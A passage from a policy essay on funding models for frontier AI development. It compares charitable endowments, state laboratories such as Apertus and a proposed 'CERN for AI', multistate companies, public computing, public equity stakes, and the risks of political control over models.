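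Chief executive Ali Farhadi left Ai2 that month to work on larger models, and Microsoft hired him and several colleagues. Board chair Bill Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Interim chief executive Peter Clark said in May that Ai2 would keep its long-term view and commitment to open science (Ai2 (2026)). Ai2 still has a five-year, $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia to build open models for science. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

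Groups of donors have also pooled their money. Current AI, which supports AI in the public interest, started in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies including Google, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. That October, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, which would spend $500 million over five years on work on how AI affects democracy, education, jobs and culture. If both received all the money they planned for, they would have about $600 million a year, or roughly 6% of what a €10 billion developer needs. They can do more good by paying for data, tools and research that companies neglect. They may also receive less than planned, since both totals depend on pledges and OpenAI's donors delivered only 13% of what they pledged.

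### A charity that relies on Google

A charity can also end up depending on a company. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation owns the business that makes the Firefox browser, and Google pays that business to make Google Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's finance chief testified in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of the business's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google, whose Chrome browser competes with Firefox, thus provided roughly three-quarters of the business's revenue.

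When the US government asked Judge Mehta to ban such payments, Mozilla opposed the ban. It argued that losing the money could destroy one of the few browsers built on technology that neither Google nor Apple controls. That may well be true, but opposing the ban also put Mozilla on the side of Google, its rival, in an antitrust case about Google's monopoly. In September 2025, Mehta let the payments continue but barred exclusive deals.

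Google's funding has not given it full control over Mozilla. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many advertising trackers by default, even though Google sells advertising. Mozilla also made Yahoo the default search engine for its American users in 2014 and returned to Google three years later. Having another buyer for the default search position gave Mozilla some independence. A non-profit AI developer that relied on one chip maker or cloud company for its computing might have no such alternative, and moving a half-trained model to another supplier would be harder than changing a search setting.

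### Who holds an endowed developer to account

The trustees of an endowed charity often choose their own successors, so outsiders have less power over them than customers have over a company or voters have over a government. This independence lets trustees turn down a profitable but risky release, but it also lets them ignore a well-founded warning.

In the United States, state attorneys general and some donors can sue a charity. In January 2026, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI ruled that Musk could seek to enforce the purpose of his gifts, even though he had made many of them through intermediaries that legally owned the money. OpenAI had argued that donors who give up control in return for a tax deduction cannot later sue. Its position has some merit, since Musk now runs a competitor and a lawsuit can tie up a charity for years. But if donors can't sue, enforcement depends almost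 entirely on public officials. A developer's users normally have no right to sue over its charitable purpose.

Donors could add other checks when they set up the fund. Universities, consumer groups and scientific academies could each appoint some of the trustees for fixed terms, and outside evaluators could publish their findings without the developer's approval. Donors could also pay in stages, with an independent panel deciding whether the developer had earned the next payment. That would bring back some of the pressure of a yearly gift, but the panel would judge the work by published criteria, and no single donor could cut off the money.

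The developer could also earn part of its budget from user fees. If fees covered a fifth of a €10 billion budget, the endowment needed at a 5% payout would fall from €200 billion to €160 billion. The managers would lose income if people stopped finding the model useful, but they would also have some of a subscription company's reasons to keep people paying.

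## Developers funded by the state

OpenAI sought government money before investors funded it. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2021 that the company had found "no interest" from the public sector. Altman thought that in a better-run country, building advanced AI would be a public project.

Governments could afford to fund a frontier developer on a scale that no foundation can. The €10 billion a year that a European developer might need is less than 0.1% of the European Union's economic output. Supporters call this approach public AI, meaning AI models or computing capacity that are publicly funded, publicly accountable and open to public use. The Public AI Network, a group of researchers and campaigners, defined it similarly in a 2024 white paper and added that the results should remain public goods permanently. In a 2025 white paper for the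 Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, Felix Sieker, Alek Tarkowski and their co-authors proposed that governments ensure at least one fully open model is always close to the frontier. They also want governments to support computing, data and models together.

A state can get involved in four main ways, and each puts a different person in charge of the money.

| Design | Who decides the budget | How often | What the developer must show to keep it |
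|---|---|---|---|
| A public body trains its own models | Parliament, then research boards | Every four years in Switzerland, with yearly budgets | Good research and some public benefit |
| Several states own a company | The governments, and later the company's customers | Whenever the company needs capital | Progress towards milestones, then sales |
| The state provides computing capacity to others | Legislatures and research agencies | Yearly in the United States, every seven years in the EU | Demand for the machines |
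| The public gets a share of private developers' profits | A law fixes the share, and legislators decide how to spend the income | Once for the share, yearly for the income | Nothing, unless the state uses its votes |

### Public bodies that train models

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-known working example. Two universities built the model and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also published the code and a detailed account of the training data. The federal body that oversees the universities provided about 20 million Swiss francs for the wider research programme from 2025 to 2028, plus time on a supercomputer the country already owned.

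A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing that went into the larger version:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training the Swiss team's model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) estimates that OpenAI used more, about 10²⁵, for GPT-4, which it had released more than two years earlier, in March 2023. The Swiss training took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $9 million at the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assume. Anthropic spent that much every four hours on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026.

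In the Swiss team's own tests, the larger Apertus model did about as well as a Llama model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier. That was a good result for the money, but well behind the frontier. Anyone can download Apertus, and the telephone company Swisscom offers it to businesses. It has no mass-market assistant comparable to ChatGPT, and download counts don't measure how many people use it.

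Low use is a common problem for state laboratories. Tan and colleagues, who want more public AI, list Spain's Salamandra and Sweden's GPT-SW3 among "publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". They blame bureaucracy, caution about copyright, and a shortage of risk capital and product expertise. Researchers in these laboratories also build their careers on publications, which don't require anyone to use the model. But an open model can be valuable to outside researchers even if it has few users.

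Juijn and colleagues call for €30 billion to €35 billion over three years in a 2024 plan written for a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. They named the plan after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

| What the money would buy | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, at €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
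| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | €6.5 billion |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** |

The energy figure looks high, since the stated assumptions about power and prices give about €0.9 billion, but the difference hardly affects the total. The staff figure is more surprising for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues think Europe would have to pay that much to compete with companies that offer leading researchers millions of dollars in shares.

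They propose that the laboratory run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, such as systems with mathematical safety guarantees, rather than copy American developers. This would suit public money, because a company has little reason to fund work that probably won't pay off and that its rivals could copy if it did. But splitting the chips equally among five programmes would leave each with only 40,000. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues considered that enough to match the models leading companies were then developing, though those companies have since bought far more chips.

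A later report, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, proposes that the EU, member countries and selected companies provide the core funding. The laboratory could also earn money from licences and by renting out chips. Representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and set its strategy, while managers would make daily decisions. The think tank recommends making the laboratory a joint undertaking, an existing type of EU body that officials could set up fairly quickly.

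Hoos and Irgens, two board members of a European network of AI laboratories, would prefer a treaty. They credit CERN's success partly to a treaty that binds its members to pay and has kept its funding stable for decades. CERN also takes only public money, so that private interests can't influence its decisions. Members can still leave a treaty, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. A treaty also takes longer to negotiate, and the proposed laboratory would cost its funders roughly eight times as much each year as CERN does.

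### A company that several states own

Tan and colleagues doubt that a research laboratory would ever build something people want to use. Their model is Airbus, which European governments created because none of their aircraft makers could compete with Boeing on its own. The governments provided money and promised orders, and each country specialised in part of the aircraft.

In the AI version, countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland would combine their laboratories or companies into one business. It would train models centrally and sell access to them under a shared brand. National branches would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues give no total budget. They suggest starting with ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing, and improving existing open models before training a new one.

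Because the company would eventually depend on sales, its managers would have a stronger reason to please users than the managers of a state laboratory. Relying on sales would also give the company commercial incentives, whoever owned its shares.

Member countries could instead regulate their branches as public utilities, like many water and electricity companies. A regulator would let each branch earn a set return on what it had invested in chips and other infrastructure:

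**yearly profit = allowed return × value of the infrastructure**

A branch allowed a 7% return on €10 billion of infrastructure would earn €700 million a year. It could raise this profit by building more, but not by showing ads or encouraging longer conversations. If the branch can borrow at 5%, every extra €1 billion of chips adds €20 million a year after interest, even if nobody needs them. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this weakness of utility regulation in 1962. This weakness would matter more for AI because chips go out of date within a few years, so the regulator would constantly have to judge which new ones were necessary.

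The economic case for a utility is also weaker than Tan and colleagues suggest. They describe the cost of each extra answer as close to zero, but Anthropic spent about 15 cents of every dollar of revenue on serving its customers. They also thought private money for training was starting to run out, but Anthropic alone raised more than $81 billion in its public offering the following year.

### Computing capacity for others

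A government can also pay for chips and let other people decide what to train on them. In January 2023 a US task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics the computing power and data that companies already have. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later, using computing time from federal agencies and from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. By September 2025 the pilot had helped more than 400 research teams. Companies that donate computing time gain goodwill and future customers, but they can stop donating.

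Some American states have their own programmes. New York's universities share a computing centre called Empire AI, which began in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, but the plan takes effect only if legislators fund it.

Europe already has several large public supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, is among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train advanced models. It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

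Much of this funding is still uncertain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and member states must at least match its contribution. France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

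The EU will promise to buy computing time once the centres are running, but it won't pay to build them. Its purchases will be worth up to 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment. Suppose a centre costs €4.5 billion, of which €3 billion is for computing equipment. The EU would buy at most €510 million of computing time. If member states bought the same amount, public customers would cover just under a quarter of the total cost, and the private owners would have to earn the rest from other customers.

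This arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for a centre that never opens, and gives its owners a strong reason to find customers. But those customers could include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. Open Future notes that the rules let such companies reserve capacity and exempt some of their services from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Bidders must explain how they would gradually attract more European customers. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips will still be American.

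### How the sums compare with Anthropic's

| Programme or company | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss research programme behind Apertus | CHF 20 million, plus computing time | Four years |
| US National AI Research Resource, as proposed | $2.6 billion | Six years |
| EU gigafactories, public money | More than €10 billion, mostly not yet committed | Several years |
| "CERN for AI", as proposed | €30–35 billion | Three years |
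| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments | $70.7 billion | Twelve months from October 2026 |
| Anthropic's cash and investments, October 2026 | $131 billion | Already on hand |

Anthropic's bills for one year are about twice what the proposed European laboratory would spend in three. This comparison is a little unfair, because most of a company's chips may be used to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending $19.4 billion a year on computing for research and development alone, while the laboratory would spend about €10.5 billion a year on everything. The laboratory could therefore do serious research near the frontier, but probably not lead it.

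The laboratory's budget also leaves out the cost of a free public assistant. Answering one question a day from each of the EU's 450 million people would cost about $3.3 billion a year at the 2 cents per message assumed earlier. Under the think tank's plan, the laboratory would avoid most of this expense by releasing models for others to run, and would serve a model itself only if releasing or licensing it would be too dangerous.

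### A public share in the profits

Some politicians would leave AI development to companies and take part of the profits for the public. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most ambitious version in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the shares permanently. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of their average value on payments to the public and on services such as housing and health care.

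Fortune (2026) reports Sanders' estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out five per cent of that each year would take $350 billion, or about the $1,000 per American that he promises. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Half of Anthropic is worth $750 billion at its offer price, so the fund would need $37.5 billion a year from the company. The other shareholders would receive the same amount, so Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year, more than its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable.

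The companies prefer a smaller share. The Financial Times reported that Altman has suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US public fund (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI had been discussing a donation of 1 to 5% with White House officials for more than a year (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). President Trump has talked about making the public "a partner" in AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers.

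A 5% stake in each of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $118 billion in total at their latest valuations. If the fund paid out 5% of that value each year, each American would get about $17 a year.

A developer receives no money for a donated stake, but it can still benefit. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it restricts that company. If a safety rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $7.5 billion and a 50% stake would lose $75 billion. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict between owning companies and regulating them.

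Sanders wants the public's shares to have the opposite effect. The fund would vote them, and its board could try to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. According to *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* (杨, 2026), the government would have as many directors as the other owners. But the fund would depend on the companies' profits, some of which would come from replacing workers. Once people were receiving $1,000 a year, they might object to any decision that reduced the payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and its politicians regularly fight over its size.

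In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would also have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. Supporters, including Wilkins and Tucker (2026) in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

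Norway avoids much of the conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad and never holding more than 10% of a company's voting shares. An American fund that owned small, non-voting stakes across the whole stock market would be similar. It would share the gains from AI without giving officials much reason to protect any one developer, but it wouldn't give the public the power over AI companies that Sanders wants.

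### Elections, prestige and regional shares

A state-funded developer has to satisfy the people who set its budget, and the next election can replace them. In August 2024, weeks after winning office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The government said the money had never been in the budget. In June 2025, it promised up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all.

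Ten months matters more in AI than in most sciences. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and did not switch it on until 2008. It was still the most powerful machine of its kind, whereas an AI model that arrived even two years late would be obsolete.

Politicians also want something to show voters. They can hold an opening ceremony for a new supercomputer and point to its place in a world ranking, but they can't do that for better answers to a small company's questions. The main ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large set of equations, which is a poor guide to whether anybody trains a useful model on it. Pursuing a high ranking can therefore draw effort away from making the machine useful, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

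When several governments fund a project, each also wants contracts and jobs at home. The European Space Agency has a formal rule that gives each member's companies work roughly in proportion to the country's contribution. This keeps members paying, but it can send work to a weaker supplier. Spreading work across countries would do more damage in AI training, because chips working on the same model must constantly exchange data at high speed. Juijn and colleagues therefore want no more than five sites. They criticise a European language-model project that divided less than €100 million among 16 countries. An equal split would give each country about €6 million, less than the estimated $9 million cost of training Apertus.

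The International Center for Future Generations offers a compromise in which sensitive work stays at one central site and partners across Europe run other programmes. Tan and colleagues would ban permanent national quotas and shut the company down if it missed its milestones. A planned shutdown is a good idea in principle, but to carry it out the governments would have to close offices in their own countries, and they could lower the targets instead.

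A fixed public budget also benefits users because, like a donation, it doesn't reward the developer for showing ads or generating extra tokens. The assistant can therefore tell someone to see a doctor or use another company's product. But the developer also receives the same money if its assistant is slow or confusing, at least until the next budget. Governments could put more pressure on a public developer to improve by giving schools and small businesses credits to spend on any approved model. The developer would then lose part of its income if they chose a different one.

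### What public broadcasters show

Public broadcasters have faced similar problems for a century. They need money from the state and must also be able to criticise it.

| Broadcaster | Source of money | Who decides, and how often | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, Britain | Mostly a licence fee that households pay | Ministers, usually for several years at a time | Ministers froze the fee for two years from 2022, when prices were rising fast |
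| ARD, ZDF and Deutschlandradio, Germany | €18.36 a month from each household | An independent commission recommends an amount, and all 16 state parliaments must agree | One state blocked an increase, and the constitutional court imposed it in 2021 |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting, United States | The federal budget | Congress, two years in advance | Congress took back $1.1 billion in 2025, and the corporation closed |

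American law barred federal officials from controlling what public stations broadcast. That protection was of little use once Congress, urged by a president who accused the broadcasters of bias, decided to stop funding them. A later vote could cancel even money that Congress had approved two years ahead.

Germany protects its broadcasters better because the constitutional court treats adequate funding as part of broadcasting freedom. State parliaments can reject the funding the commission recommends only for limited reasons, which don't include disliking the programmes. But the states failed to adopt the next recommended increase, due in January 2025, and the broadcasters went back to court.

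A similar household fee could pay for public AI. Raising €10.5 billion a year from the EU's roughly 200 million households would require about €52 from each, compared with the €220 a German household pays for broadcasting. People who never used the model would still have to pay, which would be easier to defend for something as widely useful as a road network than for a laboratory's research. The fee would therefore give the developer a reason to reach as many people as possible. The BBC publishes the share of adults it reaches each week for much the same reason, and a public AI developer might track return visits as closely as OpenAI does.

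A government can make political appointments even when funding is stable, and choosing the person in charge reduces its need to give orders. The British government chooses the BBC's chair. Richard Sharp resigned from that job in 2023 after failing to disclose fully that he had helped arrange a loan for Boris Johnson, the prime minister who picked him. There is no evidence that Sharp changed any news report.

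### Political control over what a model says

Political bias would be harder to detect in an assistant than in a broadcaster. Millions of people see the same news programme and can complain about it, while an assistant answers each person privately. A minister could ask for the assistant to describe a government policy slightly more kindly, and each user would have little to compare the answer with.

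Governments can also control what models say without owning the developers. Since August 2023, China has required AI services offered to the public, including those from private companies, to uphold "core socialist values". In 2025, the US government set conditions on the political neutrality of the models it buys. Private owners can interfere too. In May 2025, xAI's Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

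Public funding therefore gives politicians another way to control a model, but the people who design the funding can make that control easier to detect. They could publish the model's standing instructions and training methods, let independent researchers test every release, and require ministers to make any request about the model's answers in writing and publish it. Apertus already does some of this, since outsiders can inspect how the Swiss team built it.

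The proposals differ on how much influence politicians should have. The International Center for Future Generations would fill the board with national representatives, arguing that open political control is better than hidden influence. The representatives would decide only major strategic questions, but how a model describes a war or an election could easily count as one. Hoos and Irgens prefer CERN's arrangement, in which each country sends one political and one scientific delegate. The scientists might resist an improper request, though governments appoint them too.

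### The danger of concentrated power

A state already controls the police, the army and the courts. If it also owned the most capable AI, officials could use that AI to watch or manipulate citizens, and there would be no separate company to refuse. Anthropic was able to reject the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers and its own legal rights, whereas the head of a government laboratory would probably have to obey or resign.

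Sanders' fund shows how this could happen even without a state laboratory. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns about the power of the commissioners who would run the fund. The president would nominate all seven, and the Senate would confirm them. Fortune describes the commission as independent, but that might not protect its members from dismissal. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, although the law allowed removal only for specific kinds of misconduct or neglect.

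Sanders answers that power over AI is already concentrated in the hands of people nobody elected. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote its other shareholders, while voters can at least replace a government. This is a fair criticism of the present system, but half-ownership by the state wouldn't spread power very widely, because it would give a few officials influence over every large developer at once, whereas rival companies now check each other to some extent.

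Shared ownership by several democracies is a better answer, because no single government could redirect the company or laboratory. The members would have to agree on voting rules that stopped the largest contributor from dominating. They would also move more slowly, which is a disadvantage in a race but helps protect against reckless decisions.

Open models offer another safeguard, because a government can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or secretly change their copies. This works well for a model like Apertus but less well at the frontier, where a published model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The International Center for Future Generations would therefore license riskier models instead of releasing them openly, and run the most dangerous ones itself, so the state would have the most control over the models that gave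 it the most power.

Public computing capacity carries less of this risk if independent scientists decide who uses it. A government could still favour its allies when handing out computing time, but it wouldn't write the model's instructions, and a research team it turned away could look for chips elsewhere.
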